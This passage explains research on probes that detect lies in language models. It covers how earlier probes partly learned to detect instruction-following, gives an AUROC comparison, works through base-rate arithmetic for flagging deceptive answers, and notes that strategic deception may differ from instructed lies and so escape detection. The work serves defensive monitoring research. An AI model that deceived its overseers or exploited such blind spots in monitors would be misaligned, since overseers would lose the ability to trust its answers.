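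*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test. The researchers asked three language models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. At first, the true answers followed ordinary instructions and the false ones followed instructions to play a character, so a probe could score well by recognising the instructions, much as the pneumonia network could recognise the hospital. The researchers then put both kinds of answer after the same instructions.

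They also separated truth from obedience to instructions. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared the correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3.

| Probe | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
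| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney and colleagues, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Labelled true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| von Klinski and colleagues, new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Scores far below 0.5 in the last column suggest that the earlier probes had partly learned to detect obedience, a confounder in their training data. The new probe did better because its training data included cases in which the model had been told to give the wrong answer. Its improvement on the flat-earther and the other characters is more informative than its perfect score in the last column, which is unsurprising because the training removed the same confounder.

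These results also depend on counting a character's false statements as lies. The researchers chose this definition because such statements can mislead users whatever the model intends, but a probe for deceptive intent could reasonably ignore them. The researchers also expect more confounders to turn up. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for specific confounders almost perfectly, but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same instructions.

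Probes can also be improved without better training data. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that probes generalised better across datasets when they used only the main directions in which a model's internal activity varies between characters.

### Reasons to use deception probes anyway

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors, the stronger being that they could support confident claims about what a model believes. An example is the claim that there is at least a 95% chance that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They conclude that current detectors are far from supporting such claims. The best probe they built for one capable model, GLM 5.1, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91, even on lies that researchers had asked for.

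The weak hope is that a detector can be one piece of evidence among others in an investigation. Such a detector could be useful even if it detected general misbehaviour rather than lying, because people want to prevent both.

Suppose a company checks a million answers, of which 100 are deceptive, with a probe that catches 73% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 10,070 answers, of which only 73, or less than 1%, are deceptive, so one flag isn't enough reason to punish or retrain a model. But reviewers who read the flagged answers will find a deceptive one about once in every 138, compared with once in every 10,000 if they read answers at random.

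Probes also need little extra computation, because they use activity that the model produces anyway. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes probes for a related task, recognising conversations with serious real-world consequences. These probes performed about as well as language models trained for the same task, while using up to a million times less computation. A monitor that reads only the text may also miss reasoning that a model doesn't write out.

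There is some evidence that detection gets easier as models improve. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 models and found that all four tended to work better on the more capable models, although they tested this only on models told to lie. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception concerns them most and train a probe for it, rather than look for a universal detector.

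A high score is therefore a reason to look more closely, but a low score is much weaker evidence of honesty. The probe in the example misses 27 deceptive answers, and these could include the most serious cases if strategic deception differs from the instructed lies in the training data.
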